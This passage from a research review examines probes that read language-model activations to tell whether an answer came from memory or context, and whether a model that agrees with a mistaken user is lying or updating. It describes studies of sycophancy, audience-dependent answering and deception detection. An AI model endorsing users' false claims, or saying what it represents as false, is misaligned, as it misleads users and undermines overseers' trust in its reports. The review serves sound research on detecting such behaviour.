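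The answer may depend on where the probe reads activations. Most conflict experiments record them just before the model writes its answer, while a truth probe usually reads them from a statement that already contains an answer. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model doesn't have to choose a city, but it may check Sydney against its memory, the document or both. A stored answer that is missing from the activations just before a reply could still affect that check. If the model checks against both sources, there may be no activations that reflect memory alone. That would fit the results of Schouten and colleagues, who found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises.

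## Probes that read where an answer came from

A source probe reads the same kind of activations as a truth probe, but it learns to predict whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. Right and wrong answers can therefore share a label. If a model correctly recalls that the capital of Australia is Canberra and wrongly recalls that the capital of Harney County is Oregon, both answers are labeled as memory. If it copies Canberra from an accurate atlas and Sydney from a false document, both are labeled as context.

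Source labels are harder to get than truth labels. An experimenter can look up whether Canberra is Australia's capital, but not where a model got its answer. The experimenter has to infer the source from the answer or write prompts in which only one source could have supplied it.

### Labelling answers by which side wins

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) inferred where an answer came from by giving a model a context that contradicted its stored answer and checking which of the two it repeated. The study tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on thousands of simple facts. Each context stated an answer to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Given a context stating that Microsoft owns Goodreads, Phi-1.5 still gave its stored answer, "Amazon", which counted as memory. Given one stating that the US Centers for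 Disease Control and Prevention has its headquarters in Lyon, Llama-3-8B answered "Lyon", which counted as context. The study discarded answers that matched neither the stored answer nor the context.

The experimenters trained linear classifiers on activations at several points in the prompt and tested them on types of fact left out of training. The best result was 87% accuracy, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended heavily on which examples they kept when balancing the two classes, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points across random selections.

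The classifiers could predict the source even from activations at the rival answer, before the model had processed the question. The model had not answered yet, so they must have been predicting whether it would keep its stored answer or follow the context. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects appeared more often in a large collection of training text when the model kept its stored answer than when it followed the context. A classifier could therefore beat chance by detecting only how familiar the subject is. As a control, they trained classifiers on the first token of the prompt, which scored about 50%. But that token may be only "Bill" in "Bill Gates", so it carries little information about how familiar the whole name is.

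Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such labels confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. A probe trained on them may learn what makes one source prevail over the other, which doesn't help when memory and context agree. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover those cases. Labelling by the source that prevailed remains in use, for example in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which studies conflicts over capital cities. One of its two labelling methods compares only the probabilities of the stored city and the conflicting one, so it assigns a label even if the model would have written neither.

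### Forcing the model to recall or to read

Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each prompt is meant to leave the model only one source for its answer. They picked out names of people, places and other things from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They then tested whether a model could already supply each name from memory by trying to elicit it in three ways. For King Henry III, who appears in an article about the Battle of Evesham, they used a direct question, the article cut off just before his name, and a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king and Bob tells her. If the model produced the name even once, they counted it as memorized.

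They then wrote prompts ending in a cue such as "The king of England at the time was called". If the name was known, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it was unknown, they left it in the passage and removed a different name, so the model had to read it. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Brink and colleagues report results as macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of the probe's "memory" labels that are right, for example) with recall (the share of memory answers that it finds):

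F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.72 when precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for memory and context, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

The paper compared three probes. The first was a logistic regression on the final layer. The second was a logistic regression on an average of all layers, with learned weights. The third replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network.

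| Probe | First token of the answer | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Weighted layers, linear | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Weighted layers, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore predicts the label to some extent, perhaps because models tend to know the kinds of names that appear in more general passages, but the activations predict it much better. For the first token of the answer, the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B gave most weight to layer 16, the same layer where Zhao and colleagues had best predicted the source of an answer in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

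### What else the AttriWiki probe could detect

Removing the conflict between memory and context creates another problem. The memory examples all use names that the model has memorized and the prompt omits, while the context examples all use names that the model hasn't memorized and the prompt contains. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether the model has memorized the name, or whether the name appears in the prompt, without detecting which source the model used. Truth probes have the same problem when truth, memory and context always agree in training.

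Brink and colleagues ran three tests that break these links, using questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Prompt | Fact stored? | Answer in the prompt? | Result for the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, unrelated passage | yes | no | 92% labelled memory |
| Known fact, relevant passage | yes | yes | 87.1% labelled context |
| Known fact, unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | yes | yes | 72.4% accuracy |

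Both the 92% and the 87.1% are consistent with a probe that checks whether the answer appears in the prompt. The 92% rules out a probe that only detects whether a passage is present, and the 87.1% rules out one that only detects whether the model has stored the fact.

Only the passages that contain the answer by coincidence test whether the probes merely detect repetition. The linear probe was 72.4% accurate on these, much worse than on ordinary prompts, but still high enough to suggest that it detects more than repetition. The neural network fell to 54.1%, so its small advantage on AttriWiki probably came from repetition. Some of the probes' apparent errors may be correct classifications, because the experimenters didn't verify that the passages were irrelevant, and a model could have copied the answer from one.

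Repetition may also explain why the probes do better at the last token of the name than at the start of the answer. Once the model has written the whole name, attention can match it with an earlier mention in the prompt.

The results on other datasets are less informative than they look. The linear probe was 92% to 99.6% accurate on SQuAD questions that the models couldn't answer without the passage, and 95.5% to 99.6% accurate on WebQuestions, which has no passages. But all the SQuAD answers in this test came from context and all the WebQuestions answers came from memory, so a program that only checked whether there was a passage would have scored 100% on both.

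Brink and colleagues also tested their linear probe, without retraining, on conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier method. This is good evidence that a source probe doesn't need conflicts in its training data. But the probe could still be detecting whether the answer repeats text from the prompt, because the rival answer appears in these prompts and the stored one usually doesn't. The probe scored only 0.37 to 0.63 on companies and their products, probably because AttriWiki contains almost no facts of that kind.

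### Errors when the model uses the wrong source

Brink and colleagues compared error rates when the probe's label did and did not match the source the model should have used. The model should answer from memory if the passage is unrelated to the question, and from context if the passage supplies a fact missing from its memory. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the model should have used memory but the probe labelled the answer as context, and about 30% more common in the reverse case. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first case and about 26% in the second.

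Using the wrong source probably causes some of these errors, since a model that copies a name from an unrelated passage will nearly always be wrong. But a hard question could also make a model more likely both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly whichever source it uses. A model can also misread a relevant passage or recall a fact incorrectly, and many answers were wrong even when the source was appropriate.

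### Comparing activations with and without the passage

If a passage repeats text that the model saw in training, the model could give the same answer by reading the passage or by recalling the training text, and the output wouldn't show which. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called Computational Reality Monitoring, named after the human ability to tell perceived events from imagined ones.

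The method runs the model on a prompt twice, once with the passage and once without it. At each chosen layer ℓ, it takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and measures how far the passage moved them along a direction v:

displacement score = (h_with − h_without) · v

If the activations are (4, 3) with the passage and (1, 2) without it, the displacement is (3, 1). With v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. By default, v is the direction along which the displacements vary most across 100 calibration passages, so finding it requires no labels. The method also uses a few measures of how much the passage changes the output, though removing them hardly affected the results. A logistic regression then combines the scores.

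However, the regression learns to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data, so, as Yu and colleagues state, it can't identify the source of any particular answer. A model that trained on a passage might still answer by reading the copy in its prompt, and a passage that wasn't in the training data might lead the model to recall something similar. For example, a newly written article about Australia wasn't in the training data, but the model can still have learned from other text that the capital is Canberra.

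Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. The new method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best of three standard measures, which are based on the probability the model assigns to the passage, reached only 0.55 to 0.60. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it is trained on labelled passages and the probability measures aren't.

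### Training data or publication date?

The WikiMIA labels are based on the passages' dates, not on the models' training records. Yu and colleagues counted passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. But all nine models came out in 2024, so their training data could also have included many of the later passages.

A classifier can also tell old passages from new ones without querying a language model. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained one on word counts alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on WikiMIA passages of the same length, largely by using years such as 2014 and 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) similarly reports that looking for dates in a collection of research papers gave an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.678 for the best published method for detecting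 training data.

The new method succeeds on the datasets where word counts succeed and fails on the one where they fail.

| Dataset | Word counts alone | Computational Reality Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.994 | 0.71–0.95 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | 0.937 | 0.84–0.97 |
| MIMIR (Wikipedia articles) | 0.516 | 0.49–0.55 |

The simplest explanation is that the activations reflect the age or style of the passage. The controls don't rule this out. One control matched old passages with new ones on similar topics, but the passages still differed in age. Another shuffled the labels, which reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, but shuffling would do the same to a probe that detected only a passage's age.

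Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on MIMIR to its two groups of documents coming from different collections. But Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset, report in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that they took both groups from the same source, using the training and test portions of a public collection called the Pile. Even if the collections did differ, that should make the groups easier to tell apart.

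A better explanation is that the labels don't apply to these models. Pythia trained on the Pile's training portion but not its test portion, whereas Llama, Mistral and Qwen may have trained on both or neither. The failure therefore isn't strong evidence that the method can't detect training data. Running the method on Pythia with the same articles would be a fair test.

The displacement may also include the model's response to the missing passage. In a late layer of one Qwen model, the words most closely associated with the direction v included "Unfortunately", "regret" and "sorry". Yu and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about the source. But the prompt without a passage still has an empty passage heading, and the model may have been about to generate an apology for the missing text.

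### Does reusing the calibration passages inflate the results?

The 100 passages used to find v are among the 250 used to evaluate the method. This overlap matters little for the default direction, because finding it requires no labels. It matters more for a supervised version, in which v is the average displacement for passages labelled as training data minus the average for the rest. The evaluation of that version includes 100 passages whose labels helped to set v.

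Suppose the supervised direction picked up only chance differences among the calibration passages, and that this was enough to rank all of them perfectly against every other passage. If the calibration set is balanced, neither passage comes from it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs that the AUROC compares. The method would guess on those pairs and get the other 64% right:

AUROC = 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82

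A direction with no real information could therefore score as high as 0.82. The reported scores are higher, so reuse can't explain all of the result. If we replace 0.5 with an unknown a and solve for a, we get the lowest AUROC on the other passages that is consistent with each reported score.

| Model | Default direction | Supervised direction, as reported | Supervised direction, lowest value for other passages |
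|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.981 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.825 | 0.969 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.93 |

Reusing calibration passages in the test could explain the supervised direction's whole advantage on Llama and Qwen, but not on Mistral. The label-shuffling control would not have revealed this problem, because the experimenters shuffled the labels without recomputing the features. Testing only on the 150 passages outside the calibration set would show whether reuse explains the advantage.

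Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.957 with the default direction in this comparison but 0.778 in the main experiment. This discrepancy is larger than the gap the supervised direction produced on any model.

### Correctness and the use of context

Ideally, a monitor would detect both whether an answer is right and how much the model relied on the context. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

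To predict whether the model's answer would be correct, classifiers were trained on activations at the first token of the answer, with questions asked without a passage. Accuracy was about 75%, but the improvement over a simple baseline varied by model. On trivia questions, the classifier for Gemma-2-9B was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for always predicting "correct". The improvement was larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, from a baseline of 56.7% to 78.2%.

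In the experiment on context, the models received passages that were correct, incorrect or irrelevant. The incorrect passages were copies of the correct ones with the answer changed. Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of the trivia questions correctly with no passage, 88.8% with a correct passage, 57.9% with an irrelevant one and 35.8% with an incorrect one.

They then calculated two scores from the model's internal activity. The context score measures how closely the activations for the answer resemble those for the parts of the passage that received the most attention. The memory score measures how much the feed-forward layers, which earlier work links to stored facts, change the model's predicted next word. The final measure is

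Ψ = context score − λ × memory score

where λ puts the two on the same scale. When the experimenters compared a correct and an incorrect passage for the same question, Ψ was higher for the correct one 79.2% of the time, averaged over four models. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct passage only about 20% of the time. That doesn't mean they usually preferred the incorrect one, because equal confidence in both counted as a failure.

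Ψ may detect agreement with memory instead of correctness. These four models could answer between 44% and 71% of the questions without help, so a correct passage often repeated what they already stored. An experimenter could separate the two by looking only at questions where the stored answer is wrong. If Ψ tracks agreement with memory, it should tend to be higher for passages that repeat the model's mistake.

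Like the direction Minder and colleagues found, Ψ is a single number, so heavy reliance on both sources can give the same value as reliance on neither.

### Reading truth and source together

None of these experiments recorded both a truth score and a source score for the same answers, but the Canberra example shows why having both would be useful. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". A source probe reads the activations as the model answers, and a truth probe scores the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in the same prompt. If both probes work as intended, each of the four possible combinations of results suggests a different explanation for the error.

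| Source score | Truth score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| context | high | The model took Sydney from the document, and its activations represent the claim as true |
| context | low | The model repeated the document, but its activations still represent the claim as false |
| memory | high | The model has stored the wrong capital |
| memory | low | The model recalled Sydney without treating it as true, perhaps as a common mistake or a guess |

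When a false claim gets a high truth score, that score alone doesn't show whether the error came from the document or the model's memory. The source score suggests which one to correct. A source score of "context" doesn't show whether the model accepted the document's claim or was just repeating it. The truth score helps distinguish these cases, and a low one would support the response-change hypothesis.

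Even together, the scores don't show whether the answer is right. If the document had correctly named Canberra and the model had copied it, the result could also have been "context" and "high". Someone would still have to check the document against an atlas.

The source probe identifies where the answer came from, but the truth score may have a different source. If a model has stored Sydney as the capital and also copies "Sydney" from the document, the high truth score might still come from memory. To find out, the experimenter could delete the document and score the same sentence again. If the score stays high, the document wasn't needed to produce it.

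If the document and the model's memory both contain the answer "Canberra", the model's answer may not have a single source. The model might combine the two, or it might read the answer from the document when it could equally have recalled it. A probe whose only labels are "memory" and "context" will still assign one of them.

A source probe's labels are also less reliable for rare sources. Suppose 90 of 100 answers come from context and 10 from memory, and the probe is right 80% of the time for each, close to the AttriWiki probe's accuracy on conflicts. It would correctly label 8 answers as memory but also mislabel 18 context answers as memory, so fewer than a third of its "memory" labels would be right.

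## What truth probes show when a model agrees with a mistaken user

A model that would normally say the capital of Australia is Canberra may agree with a user who says it is Sydney. This is factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if the user had not made it. There are two main accounts of what happens inside the model. The lying account applies the response-change hypothesis to a user's claim, and holds that the activations still represent the claim as false even though the model agrees with it. On the updating account, the model treats the claim as evidence, and its activations now represent the claim as true or at least as more likely than before.

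The remedy depends on which account is correct. Training has to make the model report an answer it already represents as true if it is lying, or give less weight to a user's unsupported claims if it is updating.

Some updates are reasonable even when the user turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 55% to option A, 25% to D and 10% each to B and C. A user who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, picks D. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's probability for each option by the chance that this user would pick D if that option were correct:

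A: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

D: 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175

B and C: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 each

These add up to 0.25, so D now has a probability of 70% and A has 22%, and the model should switch to D. If the model had started with 97% on A and 1% on each of the others, A would still have about 92%, and a model that switched would be either lying or updating too much.

### What each probe should show

The table shows what different probes should find when the model agrees that the capital is Sydney.

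| Reading | Lying account | Updating account |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on the claim, without the user's message | low | low |
| Truth probe on the claim, after the user's message | low | higher than before |
| Source probe on the answer | context | context |
| Search for the stored answer, Canberra | present | present or absent |
| Probe trained to detect sycophantic replies | high | high |

Only a truth score taken after the user's message can clearly separate the two accounts, and it does so only if the probe tracks the model's current assessment. A probe that tracks only the model's memory would give the user's claim a low score under either account, and one that tracks only the context would give it a high score.

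An experimenter can check for both problems. When a model corrects a mistake after reading a sound proof, a suitable probe should score the new answer higher than before. When a user asks the model to repeat an obvious falsehood as part of a game, the probe should still give the falsehood a low score.

### Five kinds of truth and a set of changed answers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on ordinary truths can detect sycophancy. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

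- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether a equals c when a = b and b = c
- fictional, such as whether Peter Pan can fly
- ethical, in which the assistant judges whether an action is wrong

The main probes were logistic regressions trained on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the assistant's reply. A probe trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the others.

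To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They then asked the questions again, adding a short biography of an expert user who names an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as sycophantic. They paired each sycophantic reply with an honest one to the same question and biography, in which the model kept its original answer.

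Truth probes scored about 0.55 on the sycophancy set, close to chance. A probe trained on that set scored above 0.95, and one trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions that vary in generality, and that probes trained on a single kind of truth fail to find the most general ones.

The score of 0.55 changed little when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For these questions, the prompt supports both the honest answer and the sycophantic one, but the model's memory supports only the honest one. A probe that tracked memory would score close to 1, and a probe that tracked the context would score 0.5. The ordinary truth probes therefore rated sycophantic answers almost as true as honest ones, much as the updating account predicts.

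The probes may also have failed simply because a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" looks very different from a sentence about triangles, and because the questions are harder. An experimenter could check this by applying the same probes to right and wrong lettered answers with no user claim in the prompt. If the probes scored close to 0.5 there too, their failure on the sycophancy set would not be evidence about sycophancy.

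### What the jointly trained probe could be reading

Ying and colleagues suggest that chat models represent when they are being sycophantic, and describe the changed answers as lies. Their example makes clear that the construction of the dataset rules out another explanation, that a jointly trained probe detects only that the model agrees with the user.

| | Sycophantic reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
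| Model's answer without the user | A | A |
| User's answer | D | A |
| Model's reply to the user | D | A |
| Does the reply agree with the user? | yes | yes |
| Does the reply match the original answer? | no | yes |
| Does the user contradict the original answer? | yes | no |

The model agrees with the user in both cases, so its agreement doesn't distinguish them. If the probe does distinguish them, it could be detecting that the user contradicts the model's memory, as the classifiers of Zhao and colleagues appeared to do with passages. It could also be detecting that the reply differs from the stored answer, or that the model is less confident. A model that had sincerely changed its mind could show all of these signs, so the probe's success doesn't establish that the model was lying.

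The sycophancy rates give some support to the updating account. Llama gave in only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been more confident in its original answer. The model in the Bayes example should behave the same way, but a model that lies might also give up an answer more readily when it was unsure of it. Ying and colleagues tried to remove doubtful cases by keeping only samples in which the model gave its answer a probability above 0.5. If "its answer" means the original answer, the model that gave 55% to A would pass the filter, and its switch to D would count as a lie.

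Two more groups of examples would help show what the probe detects. In one, the user names D but the model keeps A. A probe that detects conflict would flag these replies, while one that detects falsehood would not. In the other, the model starts with a wrong answer and corrects it after reading a sound argument. If the probe flags these replies too, it is detecting a change of answer rather than a lie.

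A probe trained on all the datasets together may not find a signal they share. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for replies in the sycophancy set. The second is 1 for honest replies, −1 for sycophantic ones and 0 for ordinary statements. The direction (1, 1) classifies both sets perfectly, even though the two signals are unrelated. A probe trained only on statements would find (1, 0) and score 0.5 on the sycophancy set. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

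Another of their datasets also gives reason to doubt that the joint probe tracks truth. Its prompts instruct the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the dataset labels false statements as honest and true ones as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, or 0.72 with its ranking reversed, so it had partly learned to pick out false statements. Giving positive weight to truth would help the joint probe on ordinary statements but hurt it on this dataset, so to do well on both it must also use some other signal.

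### Geometry, steering and chat training

Ying and colleagues explain which probes transfer by comparing their directions. For two probes with directions w_A and w_B, they compute

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / [ √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) ]

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. Suppose the first of two numbers in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, which suggests that they are nearly opposite. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes give almost the same scores, and the new measure is 0.995.

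This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But it describes the transfer results more than it explains them, because its formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well.

To find general and specific directions, the researchers repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, first on all the datasets together and then on each one separately. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along these directions on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions raised the log of the ratio between a right answer's probability and a wrong one's by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent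 to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93. The questions contained no user claims, so the test doesn't show how either kind of direction affects sycophancy.

Chat training makes sycophancy harder for ordinary truth probes to detect. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly.

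Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods in the model's activations. Another explanation, based on the updating account, is that chat training teaches the model to rely more on what the user tells it, so the user's claim has a larger effect on the truth reading. This would fit the effect of instruction tuning that Schouten and colleagues found in OLMo-7B.

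### Probes trained to detect sycophancy

Other researchers have trained probes directly on sycophantic replies, but the labels often leave the same question open. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which the assistant first disagrees with a user and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Some conversations were about facts and others about opinions. They trained the probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that held firm.

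| Model | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts | Text-only classifier, facts | Text-only classifier, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and that Llama represents them more differently. Steering supports this conclusion. A direction found with one kind changed the rate of the other by 64 to 82 percentage points in Gemma, but by only 11 to 19 points in Llama.

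These results are weak evidence about whether the models were lying. Opinions have no true answer, so the signal shared by Gemma's two kinds of sycophancy can't be that the user's claim is false. It is more likely that the model gave in. Here, unlike in Ying's dataset, the sycophantic replies agree with the user and the others don't. The last two columns of the table also show that a classifier could usually identify sycophancy from the words alone. For example, one of Gemma's sycophantic replies begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!"

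Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid this problem by making the assistant agree every time. In each pair of conversations, the user makes a true claim in one and a false claim in the other, and the assistant gives the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." The probe has to identify the conversation with the false claim, and it can't use the reply to do so. With a million training labels, the probes' errors on this task fell steadily as the Qwen2.5 models grew.

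This is evidence that agreeing with the user doesn't remove all the information about whether a claim is false. But the probes learned from labelled examples of such conversations, so they show that the information is available, not that the model treats the claim as false. The probes may also use associations between names. In one example, the false claim puts a politician named A. Boovaraghamoorthy in the Nazi party, and the true one puts him in an Indian party. A probe could get this right by associating his name with the Indian party, even if the model had stored nothing about him.

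The replies were also scripted, and most of the models were base models. Wu and Wei kept only claims that a small Qwen model could judge correctly. A larger model probably represents most of them correctly too, but the test doesn't show what would happen if it generated the agreement itself.

### The Hypocrisy Gap

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, try to measure the difference between what a model represents as true and what it tells a user. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They then fit a linear truth probe to that list, using neutral questions about whether a claim is correct. The score is

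H = T − F

where T is the probe's score for the correct claim under the neutral question, and F is its average score over the explanation that the model gives after a user has asserted a wrong answer. Both are standardised so that they are on the same scale. A large H is supposed to mean that the model knows the truth but explains it away.

T can't show whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user was persuaded or lied, because the neutral question doesn't contain the user's claim. If the model had the correct answer beforehand, T would be the same in both cases. Similarly, if one of Loftus's misled witnesses had recognised the right sign before reading the questionnaire, that wouldn't show that she was lying when she later chose the wrong one.

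T also adds little to the score's accuracy. F was usually lower when the model agreed with the user, so treating a lower F as a sign of agreement gives a detector that works without measuring prior belief. The table compares the AUROCs for detecting agreement with a mistaken user.

| Model | H | T alone | F alone | F with its ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.237 | 0.763 |
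| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

The reversed F does better than H on two of the three models, although Shiromani and colleagues describe F as a poor indicator of sycophancy.

The low F in sycophantic runs is some evidence that the model is lying, since its explanation should score as true if the user had persuaded it. However, explanations that defend a wrong answer also differ in wording from those that reject it, and averaging over the whole explanation mixes the effects of wording with any judgement of truth. Shiromani and colleagues also warn that "internal belief" is only shorthand for alignment with a direction learned from one style of prompt.

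### When the user's answer takes the lead

Tracking the answer through the layers can show whether a model favors the right answer in earlier layers and then switches to another. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that came with a user's wrong opinion. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they might have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the user's opinion changed a correct answer.

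The researchers used the logit lens to read off a score l for each of the four options at every layer. They rescaled these scores to run from 0 for the least favoured option to 1 for the most favoured:

decision score of x = (l_x − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

If options A to D score 5, 9, 3 and 4, B has a decision score of 1 and A has (5 − 3)/(9 − 3) = 0.33.

In Llama-3.1-8B, no option had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Without the user's opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead in the same layers, and the model never developed a strong preference for the correct one. These results suggest that the user's claim prevents that preference from forming, although the paper's title uses the word "overridden".

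This fits the updating account better than a simple one in which the model works out the right answer and then swaps it for the user's. But the logit lens only shows which answer the model is preparing to give, which may differ from the one it represents as true. The correct answer might still be represented at another position in the prompt, or in a form the logit lens can't read. Sutradhar and Roger found words for falsehood in a compliant model's activations, which supports that possibility.

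### Changing who makes the claim

If a model agrees with a user to please them, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose questions that each model answered correctly by itself, then added a sentence attributing a plausible wrong option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

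All of these sources changed some of the models' answers, and the credible ones changed far more than the user did. In another version, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models followed the source more often when this figure was higher. When the user reported what a lookup tool had returned, most models followed the report nearly as often as they followed a result from the tool itself.

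The researchers also wrote prompts in which the user and a source supported different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A strong tendency to please the user should have produced the opposite result.

Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person with no credentials. Wang, Li and colleagues had likewise found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe", but that calling the user a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of evidence. However, those models were older and much smaller, and newer models may be better at judging credibility. Alternatively, models may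 discount what users say about their own expertise.

### A private grader

Models might also adjust their answers to the audience, even if they treat the user as one source among several. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

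This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers tested whether the models could use them. The models had to choose between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned points either way. In one version, RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, so RELAY was the better choice when the user could see the response and SAFE was better when only the grader could. In other versions, SAFE was better in both conditions, so a model couldn't succeed just by choosing RELAY whenever the user could see the response. The researchers also used separate questions to check that the models understood who would read the answer.

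The experiment is evidence against the models deliberately trying to please a particular reader, but it doesn't rule out other versions of the lying account. Training may have given the models a habit of agreeing that persists even when there is nobody to please. The prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed much of the incentive to please the user even when the user could see the answer. That would leave little difference between the conditions to detect.

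### Less sycophantic or more stubborn?

A model can look less sycophantic simply because it rarely changes its answers. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, in which a user or a reliable source now supported the correct answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggested answer across both kinds of question.

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source |
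|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted too much from users, yet it distinguished between the two kinds of source by 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. The researchers tried system prompts that warned against agreeing with users but didn't mention other sources, and in open models they also steered the activations. The more a method reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce acceptance of reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

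### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without using the same parts of the model. To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that support sycophancy. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ on a sycophantic reply, where a higher loss means a less likely reply:

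predicted change = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

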